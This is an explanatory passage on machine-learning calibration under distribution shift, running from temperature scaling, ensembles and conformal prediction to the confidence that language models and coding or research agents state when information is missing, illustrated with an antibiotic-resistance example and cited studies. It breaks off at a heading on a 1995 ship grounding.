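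Correcting for a hidden variable requires additional information. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* points out that no guarantee is possible without assumptions, since the old and new conditions could differ in any way. Its method can recover the best predictor for the new conditions if the data include both a proxy for the hidden variable and an intermediate quantity through which the inputs affect the outcome, or if there are data from several different environments. For the hospital, a proxy might be a recent stay in a nursing home where the resistant strain is common.

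A change in inputs can also remove information. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) separates ordinary input shifts, where the relation between input and answer still holds, from cases where the input contains less information about the answer. Heavy cloud in a satellite image is an example of both, because it makes the image look unusual and hides the ground.

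### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction, *temperature scaling*, divides all of a classifier's scores by one number, T, before applying softmax. A T above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the predicted label. Engineers choose the T that best fits the held-out data. Suppose the antibiotic classifier gave a raw confidence of 97%. With two labels, this corresponds to a gap of 3.48 between their scores. Dividing by a T of 1.54 reduces the gap to about 2.25, which gives a confidence of 90.5%.

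In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that modern neural networks are often overconfident and that temperature scaling largely corrects this on familiar data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that temperature scaling reduced a standard network's calibration error from 4.16% to 1.14% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

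The method assumes that the T that fits the held-out cases will also fit the new ones. For the hospital, the right T after the epidemic would be about 2.9, but this can't be calculated from the readings, so T stays at 1.54 and the overstatement is 13.5 percentage points.

Temperature scaling can fail even when the change in conditions is easy to see. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image networks on four collections of satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each network, fitted the temperature parameter T on 400 clean images, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and calibration error was around 4%. At the third level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%. The calibration error of the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images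 was 40.0% without temperature scaling and 40.3% with it. For those pretrained on everyday photographs, the figures were 24.1% and 25.1%. Lehmann and colleagues note that Ovadia and colleagues reported the same kind of failure in 2019.

Almost all of this error was overconfidence. Choosing the network with the best calibration on clean images would not have helped much, because the ranking on clean images had almost no relation to the ranking under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order). Users could not have avoided the errors by setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions either, because as the cloud thickened, this eventually stopped improving accuracy on the rest. In the antibiotic example, this approach fails immediately because every patient has the same 90.5% estimate, including those with the resistant strain.

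The clouds were artificial, and the networks stayed fixed while only the final classifier was trained. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examines natural shifts more broadly, across 420 models and eight tasks. The shifts include new hospital scanners, different ways of staining tissue and different patient populations. For single models, the most effective correction was to add a few unrelated photographs of textures when fitting the calibration. About one for every ten ordinary images worked well. This improved calibration under shift but often made it worse on familiar data.

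One plausible reason is that the extra images lower the model's confidence in general. If the hospital likewise lowered its figure to 84%, the figure would be 7 points too high during the epidemic and 6.5 points too low in a normal year. Lehmann and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a Gaussian-process classifier, which represents a range of possible functions instead of one. The classifier roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%. Lower confidence is useful if conditions are about to get worse, but the hospital can't tell from the readings whether that will happen.

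### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of models, usually trained from different random starting points, whose predictions are averaged. Its members tend to agree on familiar cases but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, and disagreement makes the average less confident. This works only if the members make different errors.

In a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles kept their calibration under shift better than single models corrected after training. Newer evidence also mostly favors ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction they used. For shifted data, calibrating each member before averaging worked best. Adding texture images helped single models but often made the ensembles worse.

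The satellite results were weaker: Lehmann and colleagues averaged five classifiers, which helped only partly under moderate cloud. For one network, the ensemble reduced the calibration error by 2.6 percentage points at the third level of cloud and increased it by 2.7 points at the fifth. The two studies' results may differ because the satellite classifiers had more in common. Roschewitz and colleagues drew their ensemble members from a pool of separately trained models with different designs, while all five satellite classifiers used the output of the same fixed network. If that output was misleading for a cloudy image, all five classifiers used the same misleading input.

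The problem is more extreme in the antibiotic example. Each member is trained on records in which patients with these readings recovered 90.5% of the time, so each member's estimate is about 90.5%, and so is their average. Adding members or varying their design makes no difference, because none of them has data on the strain.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible labels instead of a single probability. The user chooses a coverage level, such as 90%, and the method guarantees that the set contains the true label at least that often. As Jiménez and colleagues note, the guarantee holds for any underlying model and any sample size. But it assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as with cards from a well-shuffled deck.

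For each held-out patient, the software calculates a score for how badly the true outcome fits the prediction, commonly one minus the probability that the classifier gave to that outcome. If there are 1,000 held-out patients, the 905 who were cured get a score of 0.095 and the other 95 get a score of 0.905. For 90% coverage, the software uses the 901st smallest score (0.9 × 1,001, rounded up) as its cutoff, which is 0.095. Each new patient's prediction set then contains every outcome with a score no higher than the cutoff, which here means "cure" alone.

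At 10% prevalence, this set contains the true outcome for 90.5% of patients, as the theorem guarantees. At 40% prevalence, the same set contains the true outcome for only 77%. The theorem is still correct, but its assumption no longer holds because the new patients have a different mix of strains. If the hospital had asked for 95% coverage, the cutoff would have been the 951st score, 0.905, and every set would have contained both "cure" and "no cure", which is right at any prevalence but gives the doctor no information.

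A reweighted form of the method handles covariate shift by weighting each held-out case by the current frequency of its inputs divided by their old frequency, so cases that have become more common count more. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) describes the same ratio as a way to adapt a classifier to new conditions. The reweighted guarantee assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed, that the weights are accurate, and that the old data include every kind of case that now occurs. In the antibiotic example, the readings are as common as before, so every weight is 1 and reweighting leaves coverage at 77%.

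If the laboratory had recorded the strain, reweighting would work. Patients with the resistant strain would get a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the others would get 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. The weighted share of cures in the old records would be

0.1 × 4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (2/3) × 0.95 = 0.2 + 0.57 = 0.77

With just one more column in the records, the software would calculate that "cure" alone no longer reaches 90% and would add "no cure" to the set.

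### Deployed medical models

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to estimate each patient's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. It covers more than five million people and uses a standard statistical formula (logistic regression), which its developers fitted to records from 2016. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the original formula to each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the predictions with the outcomes in the following months:

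| Year of prediction | Average predicted risk | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.88% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% |

The model's average prediction was the same in 2020 as in 2016, but by 2020 it overstated the risk by about a quarter. The model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). Among the patients it placed in the top tenth for risk, the share who died or went into hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

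The break coincides with the COVID-19 pandemic, and Kolla and colleagues mention that quarantine measures can reduce hospital admissions. This resembles the antibiotic example because the model had no variable for a pandemic and its average prediction did not reveal the change. But here nineteen input variables also shifted noticeably, including office visits and telehealth use, so monitoring the individual inputs could have detected the shift. Retraining the model without the variables linked to the drift did not reduce it, which suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed as well, though Kolla and colleagues did not measure that relation directly.

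Calibration can also fail before other measures show a problem. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, while the models stayed unchanged. The main measure was the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The slopes were close to 1 before deployment and between 0.69 and 0.89 after the first six months of use. In a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the slope had already fallen from 0.99 to 0.86 during those six months, while the AUC had fallen only from 0.80 to 0.79.

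The decline in calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patient population. People could therefore have seen part of the problem in the inputs, but not in the patient characteristics they would usually check. The study covered only four systems and included no experiment, so it can't establish that the missing data caused the decline.

A score can also mean different things in different places. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which 731 US hospitals use, rates patients from 0 to 100. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, even though each had tuned the model on its own past patients. This shows that a threshold chosen in one hospital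 may not suit another, though it doesn't directly measure calibration.

Many developers never check calibration. The systematic review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* found that only about a third of the models in clinical use had been assessed for it at all.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's ignorance, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a coin toss, which stays unpredictable however much one knows about the odds. For epistemic uncertainty, it uses a deck of cards. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1 in 52 if the deck is complete and standard, but an unknown deck may have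 duplicates, jokers or missing cards. Each draw from the unknown deck reduces this uncertainty a little.

For an ensemble, the standard calculation is

total variance = average variance within members + variance between members

The first term is the aleatoric estimate and the second is the epistemic estimate. In the antibiotic example, each member puts the probability of a cure at 0.905, so the variance within each is 0.905 × 0.095, or about 0.086. The members agree, so the variance between them is zero and the ensemble treats all of the uncertainty as chance.

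This is misleading even before the epidemic. A test for the strain would split the patients into a group with a 95% chance of cure and a group with a 50% chance, and the average variance within the groups would be about 0.068. About a fifth of the supposedly irreducible uncertainty would disappear. Uncertainty that appears aleatoric given one set of inputs can be epistemic for a hospital that can order another test. The hospital would not discover this by collecting more records of the same kind.

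### The dispute over epistemic estimates

Jiménez and colleagues call current estimates of epistemic uncertainty incomplete, partly because an ensemble's spread leaves out bias. They also show where the missing error goes. A network that learns to predict both a value and the noise around it can learn the noise only from its own errors. If f(x) is the true average and f̂(x) is the network's prediction, the noise it learns is

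learned noise = true noise + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

With a true noise variance of 0.01 and a systematic error of 0.5, the network learns a variance of 0.26. Of that, 0.25 comes from the systematic error, which a better model could correct, but the network outputs all of it as aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty. An engineer who trusts that label would stop looking for a fix.

Ensembles can also underestimate the variance itself. A trained model depends on random choices made during training and on which data happened to be in the training set. The members of an ordinary ensemble all learn from the same data, so they differ only in the random choices. To measure what this leaves out, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 artificial datasets from one known process and trained 10 networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of 10 networks underestimated the variance across all 200 networks. Resampling the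 training data for each member, another common method, also underestimated it.

They therefore recommend that people treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds and assess bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. This is sound advice, but a lower bound can be uninformative, as in the antibiotic example, where it is zero. The danger there comes from what Jiménez and colleagues call distributional uncertainty, the possibility that P(Y|X) has changed since training. Held-out data from before the epidemic can't reveal such a change either.

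The reply, *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test of whether an ensemble's spread can be trusted. Ordinary calibration groups cases by their average prediction. The new test, *epistemic calibration*, groups them by the whole pattern of members' predictions and requires the average prediction in each group to match the observed frequency. Equivalently, the variance between members must equal their average squared distance from that frequency. Suppose two members predict 0.8 and 0.6 for every case in a group, so their average is 0.7 and their variance is 0.01. If the event happens in 70% of these cases, the average squared distance is also 0.01 and the ensemble passes. If it happens in 50%, the average squared distance is 0.05 and the ensemble fails.

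On this test, a Bayesian version of logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on simple artificial data, but on CIFAR-10 it was among the worst of the methods designed to produce this kind of spread, because its linear boundaries did not suit the problem. Two methods that randomly switch off parts of a neural network did much better on CIFAR-10. The test needs a lot of data, since the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of members.

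The reply presents its position as a complement to that of Jiménez and colleagues, and the two are compatible because they measure error against different quantities. Jiménez and colleagues compare a prediction with the true probability for each exact input, which is unknown outside artificial data. The reply compares it with the observed frequency among cases that receive the same predictions, which anyone with enough outcomes can estimate. The reply also proves that once an ensemble passes the test, its spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the average prediction, so strong disagreement within the ensemble is not a sign that the average is wrong.

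At 10% prevalence, the antibiotic ensemble passes the test perfectly. Its members all predict 0.905, which matches the observed frequency, so the variance and the squared distance are both zero. At 40%, the members still predict 0.905 but the observed frequency is 0.77. The variance is still zero, but the squared distance is now (0.905 − 0.77)², or about 0.018. Passing the test therefore justifies trust only for the period and range of inputs tested, and only new outcomes can show when that trust is no longer justified.

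Manchingal and colleagues favor representing ignorance with ranges or sets of probabilities instead of single ones. They report that models that do this separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones better than ordinary ensembles do, although the unfamiliar images in those tests were visibly different. A range could be very useful for the antibiotic. If the resistant strain might account for between 0% and 40% of cases, the chance of a cure lies between 77% and 95%. But the 40% can't come from the classifier's records, so it has to come from someone who knows that resistance exists and has some idea of how far it could spread.

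## How language models state confidence when information is missing

Anyone who read the antibiotic classifier's fixed list of inputs could see that the bacterial strain was missing. A language model has no such list. It works from its *context*, which is the question plus any text the user or the software supplies, and that text may omit the fact that decides the answer.

In a real distribution agreement discussed in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), one clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the "Trademarks", which the contract elsewhere defines as only the names listed in an exhibit. The distributor therefore doesn't have to report use of a similar name that is not on the list. Nothing in the reporting clause indicates this narrow meaning, and when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra saw the clause without the definition, it was wrong about whether the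 distributor had to report such a name. Models commonly lack definitions like this because many systems show them only a few passages retrieved from a long document. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests on contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence estimate

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask it to add a number from 0 to 100 to its answer. The model generates this *stated confidence* in the same way as any other text, so the number depends on the wording of the request as well as on the evidence. Nazzal (2026) found in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* that presenting two possible diagnoses by name instead of by letter lowered a model's stated confidence by about 3 points.

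Software can also read the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. A language model produces one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, the software applies softmax to the scores for the tokens A, B, C and D, which converts them into probabilities that add up to one even if all four options are wrong. These probabilities are therefore conditional on the right answer being on the list. For longer answers, software can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, but the average partly measures how predictable the wording is.

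Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals. The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts the answers. One measure of confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Another is entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of samples that give answer k. Entropy is zero when all samples agree, and it grows as the answers spread out. van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, illustrates this with a question about the theme of Super Bowl 50. Without the passage that contained the answer, two of five samples were "Celebration of Champions" and the other three all differed. The most common answer has a share of 0.4, and the entropy is about 1.33. With the passage, every sample was "golden anniversary", which is right, so the share is 1 and the entropy is 0.

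All three methods produce estimates that are conditional on the model's training and the context, because the model has no other information. For the distributor's question, "yes" might have a stated confidence of 95% and a token probability close to one, and it might be the answer in all ten samples. Each figure would be reasonable if the contract contained only that clause.

Many models also overstate their confidence on questions that contain all the information needed to answer them. As with the delivery robot, an engineer can correct this general overconfidence by rescaling the figures, but correcting an omission requires information from outside the model. Researchers can separate the two problems by asking the same questions with and without the information. The amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy on the complete questions is general overconfidence, and any increase in that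 amount when they remove the information is due to the omission.

### Wrong answers that repeat

Van Buuren tested GPT-4o mini on 400 questions about short passages from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension collection. The model answered each question ten times at each of five levels of context, from the full passage down to none. As the passage got shorter, accuracy fell much faster than the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one. In a subset of 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy dropped to 5%, while that share was still 52%.

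The missing passage accounts for the whole 47-point gap between confidence and accuracy in this subset. The subset includes only questions with an entropy of at most 0.05 when the full passage was present. All ten samples must agree to reach that level, since a nine-to-one split gives 0.33. Accuracy also had to be much higher with the passage than without it, so the ten identical answers must have been right. Confidence and accuracy therefore both started at 1.00. Removing the passage lowered accuracy by 95 points and confidence by 48.

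Entropy tracked the loss of accuracy slightly better than the share of the most common answer did. Across all 400 questions with half of each passage, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, and the share of the most common answer explained 19%. The 148-question subset makes entropy look better because van Buuren chose it partly for high entropy without the passage. Neither measure can detect an error that the model repeats every time. On 41 of the 400 questions, the model was right with the passage but consistently gave the same wrong answer without it. For example, without a passage about American football, it answered that "AFC" stood for the Asian Football Confederation.

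Van Buuren also suggests measuring how much the entropy falls when the model receives the context. The full passages reduced it by about 80%. This is an easy way to find out whether a text influences the answer, but an incomplete text can influence it too. The reporting clause might well lead the model to replace varied guesses about the distributor's duties with the same wrong answer every time.

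Wu and Xiao looked for the conditions that produce such errors. They designed vocabularies for an imaginary trading desk and restaurant group that mixed everyday words given new meanings, invented words, and everyday words with their usual meanings. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions about redefined words wrong, compared with 25% for invented words and 15% for words with their usual meanings. GPT-6 Astra's error rates were lower but in the same order, at 37%, 13% and 4%. The invented words were the rarest, so unfamiliarity can't explain why the redefined words produced the most errors.

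Asking again did not help much. Of 229 questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash first got wrong, it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples on 93, and a majority vote was still wrong on 142. The model's stated confidence was no better guide to its errors. The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.72 for invented words, which leave a visible gap in the text, and 0.46 for redefined words, which look familiar but have a hidden meaning.

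Supplying the definition raised the model's accuracy on these vocabularies from 70% to 97%. Asking the model to write its own definition first raised accuracy only to 71%, because it fixed 86 errors but created 79 new ones. A source definition also made confidence more useful in a test of Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score with each answer. On contract questions, adding a short definition drafted from the contract raised the score's AUC for detecting Jev's errors from 0.64 to 0.87. Part of that rise may come from a change in which questions Jev got wrong, but the result suggests that the score was poor mainly because the definition was missing.

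Errors on real contracts were harder to correct. When GPT-5.6 Terra received the contract's own wording, it corrected about half of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Definitions can refer to other parts of a contract, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit. Some apparent errors may also come from mistakes in the answer keys, which a model had drafted. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, chosen mostly because two checking models disagreed about them, and found 14 to be invalid or unsupported by the source. Removing those 14 barely changed the results, but most of the other keys remain unreviewed, so the general pattern is more secure than the exact error rates.

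### Whether stated confidence falls far enough

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. In one experiment they added warnings to the questions, the strongest being that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-4o's average stated confidence went from 91% to 90%, and the other models' confidence changed little more. The warnings removed no facts and accuracy barely changed, so there was little reason for confidence to fall, though the researchers interpret the result as a failure to take in uncertainty. The experiment does show general overconfidence, above all in Mistral 7B, which reported 99% confidence and was right half the time.

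In the other experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that choice as correct. The gaps below are stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap on original questions | Confidence after removal | Correct after removal | Gap after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −2 | 69% | 19% | 50 |
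| GPT-4o | 13 | 86% | 38% | 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 87% | 37% | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 97% | 16% | 81 |
| Mistral 7B | 49 | 100% | 24% | 76 |

GPT-5 and Mistral 7B both ended with large gaps between confidence and accuracy, but for different reasons. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on the original questions, so its 50-point gap is entirely due to the missing information. Rescaling its confidence on complete questions would not have helped prevent it. Nearly two-thirds of Mistral 7B's final gap was already present on the original questions.

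The experiment removed an answer option, though, and left all the facts about the patient in place. A model that could identify the right drug had enough information but a faulty list of options, and it may have picked the next-best drug. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether models reject a bad set of options than of whether they detect a missing test result.

The study also shows that different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give very different results. After the removal, Llama 3's stated confidence averaged 97%, but the token probability of its chosen answer averaged 28%, barely above the 25% that an even split among four options would give. Llama 3's results need some caution because the study reports more confident errors for it than total errors. GPT-4o's token probability, by contrast, averaged 88%, slightly above its stated confidence.

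Nazzal provides the main evidence on the other side. Nazzal had GPT-4.1 nano read 45 invented case descriptions, each in three prompt formats, and choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive impairment caused by depression. Some descriptions left out items such as cognitive test results or a relative's account. The prompt defined confidence as the probability that the choice was correct "based only on the information provided", which explicitly requests a conditional estimate.

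When the evidence favored one diagnosis, the model's average confidence was 84% on clear cases and 73% on those with missing information, while its accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. Confidence fell by more than accuracy and stayed below it, so the drop in confidence was large enough. When the evidence favored neither diagnosis, confidence should have been about 50%, but it was 70% with clear information and 64% with some of it missing. That 64% was 21 points below the 85% the model gave its clearest cases, but reaching 50% would have taken a drop of 35 points. The model reported that it needed more information in every one of these balanced cases, so its yes-or-no answer about needing information was a better warning than its confidence estimate.

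Conflicting evidence did not reliably lower the model's confidence. When moderate signs of Alzheimer-type decline appeared alongside signs of depression, the model was right in four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. These trials used only three case descriptions, each in three formats, so the result may be peculiar to those cases. Still, it suggests that the model responded more to missing facts than to conflicting ones.

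The gaps in Nazzal's descriptions may have been easy to see, because the descriptions came from a stock of prepared phrases that included cues about missing information, and the prompt asked directly whether the model needed more. This would fit Wu and Xiao's results, in which stated confidence gave some warning about invented words and none about familiar ones. A model can lower its confidence when the text shows that something is missing, but nothing in the distributor's clause shows this.

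### Checking the facts against an outside list

In law, a decision-maker who lacks a necessary fact is supposed to get it before deciding. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI systems do this with unemployment benefit claims. Working with Colorado's labor department, they wrote 250 questions and left one to four critical facts out of 56% of them. All the systems had the relevant statutes and the state's guidance for adjudicators. The correct response to an incomplete case was "inconclusive".

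| System | Complete cases, standard prompt | Incomplete cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, told to defer | Incomplete cases, told to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

The study recorded decisions and no confidence figures, but readers will assume that the facts support a firm decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The high scores on complete cases rule out a general inability to apply the law, so the failure comes from the missing facts. The standard prompt contributed to it by asking for a "clear determination". Three models were also tested with an instruction to answer "inconclusive" when critical facts were missing. This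 helped all three, but it also made GPT-5.2 withhold decisions it should have made.

Afane and colleagues then built a procedure called SPEC that makes the search for gaps a separate task. The software first retrieves the passages of law and guidance that apply to the case. One instance of the model turns them into a checklist of required facts without judging the case. Another compares each item with the case and either quotes the words that satisfy it or marks it as unaddressed. A third reviews this work and checks whether any unaddressed item could change the outcome. The system makes a decision only if none could; otherwise, it lists the facts someone needs to find.

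Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was right on 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. Separating the roles seems to matter, since accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70% when Afane and colleagues merged the reviewer with the instance that compares facts. When they added instructions about finding gaps to other prompting methods, such as step-by-step reasoning, those methods were right on at least 84% of incomplete cases, but their accuracy on complete cases fell to between 50% and 74%.

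The checklist comes from the state's guidance, which experienced adjudicators use to decide what they need to know, so the model doesn't have to work out from the case alone which facts are missing. Similarly, Wu and Xiao's definitions helped when they came from the source document but hardly at all when they came from the model. SPEC's decisions are still conditional because they assume the guidance names every fact that matters, and few fields have guidance as thorough as that in benefits law. The test cases were also tidier than real ones, in which facts are often vague or disputed rather than absent.

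### Agents that predict their own success

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Its user would like to know the chance of success before paying for the work, while the agent is working, or at least before relying on the result.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates at all of these points for 100 programming tasks. For each task, one agent wrote a *patch*, a set of changes to existing software, and separate agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. The estimators could read the code but not run it. One saw only the task and the existing code. Others gave estimates when the work was a quarter, half and three-quarters done, and another reviewed the finished patch. A second reviewer was told to look for bugs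 before giving an estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Estimates this far above the success rate at both the start and end of the task suggest general overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, simply rescaling the reviewer's estimates cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while looking for bugs cut it only to 0.30. But the estimates had an AUC of only 0.58, so after rescaling they would be right on average but would do little to distinguish patches that worked from those that failed.

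One task in the study looks more like a case of omission. The agent had to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser built on Google's Chromium. Before the work began, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was having to know the exact name of a Chromium setting without an outside reference. After the work, a different agent on the same model read the patch, found that its logic seemed sound, and gave an 82% chance. The patch failed. Whatever caused the failure, the patch was no evidence about the risk the first estimator had identified, because it contained a plausible name that would look the same to a reviewer whether or not it was right.

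On a task from the Open Library website, a stricter review caught a problem that the ordinary one missed. The ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a patch that added a field to a list. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave 25%, because it noticed that another part of the code would still drop the field before anyone saw it. That patch also failed. A closer reading helped because the deciding fact was in the code. In the qutebrowser case, it could at most have raised the question again, since the answer was outside the files.

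The estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, with AUCs of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2 Codex and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, one reason may be that a finished patch draws attention away from what nobody has checked, as the qutebrowser case suggests.

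Watching the work in progress did not help much. Kaddour and colleagues found that the average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. By contrast, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of 499 programming tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went. The two studies used different tasks. Barkan and colleagues also questioned the working agent itself, while Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent told to look for signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls may therefore depend on the method. The problem in both studies is mostly general overconfidence, since the researchers withheld nothing from the models.

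In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) long research tasks. The models searched the web to answer hard questions and stated their confidence at every step. Confidence stated at the end of a task separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an average AUC above 0.60.

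Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the agent switched to a different line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then jumped to 85% when a new combination of search terms led to the right man. The early estimates applied to searches that the agent later gave up. In effect, an estimate made partway through a run is conditional on the current approach and omits those the agent has yet to try.

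The confidence estimates were also too high throughout, averaging 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end, while the agents succeeded 31% of the time. Rescaling could correct this, but it would leave the AUC at 0.60 because it keeps the estimates in the same order. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final estimate and restarting if it is low. In their tests, restarting whenever final confidence was below 90% produced more right answers than making the agent stop and reconsider during the run, for a similar number of steps. Programming may be different, because an agent that has already changed files can't abandon its approach as easily. On a set of command-line tasks, the halfway AUC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

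### Learning from outcomes

If general overconfidence is the problem, a record of successes and failures should reduce it. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and kept the results of earlier contracts in the model's context. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts and making a profit, while GPT-4.1 continued to accept nearly everything and roughly broke even. Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it declined more contracts, not because it got better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. Every model still predicted success more than half the time after repeated failures, but given those predictions, the models' decisions were close to rational.

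Training can go further than a few examples in the context. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to state at each step the chance that the whole task would succeed. The agent attempts each task several times, and the final result of an attempt becomes the label for every step in it. If c is the confidence at a step and Y is 1 for eventual success and 0 for failure, the agent receives the reward

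r = 1 − (c − Y)²

which is one minus the Brier score for that step. Like a forecaster graded by that score, the agent therefore earns the most on average by stating the true chance.

Hathidara first trained the model on recorded attempts in three simulated environments. The AUC of its confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld (household chores), from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld (text adventures), and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop (an online store). Six versions of the reward formula gave similar results in WebShop, while training on the task alone left the AUC at 0.56.

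Much of this gain is possible without understanding the task. A formula using only the number of steps so far and the output length reached AUCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, higher than the trained confidence in the first two environments. After Hathidara removed the influence of those two quantities, the trained confidence still had AUCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with roughly 0.5 before training, so the model had learned more than step count and output length.

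Further training on live attempts at household chores greatly reduced the agent's general overconfidence, lowering its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. The trained agent could also recognize from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It had more trouble distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, which a user would need to catch a single mistake.

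Training on outcomes also makes the agent's confidence estimates reflect the average effect of factors it never observes, such as drawers that sometimes jam. As with the antibiotic classifier and the resistant strain, the estimates stay accurate only while those factors remain as common as they were during training.

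## Why checks that share the same inputs miss the same factor

A dispatcher who doubts the delivery robot's 95% confidence might run the trip through a second planner. But if that planner also lacks a variable for ice, the two will agree as readily on icy mornings as on dry ones. In 1995, a cruise ship's navigation system ran this kind of check for more than a day while the ship drifted toward a sandbank.

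### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

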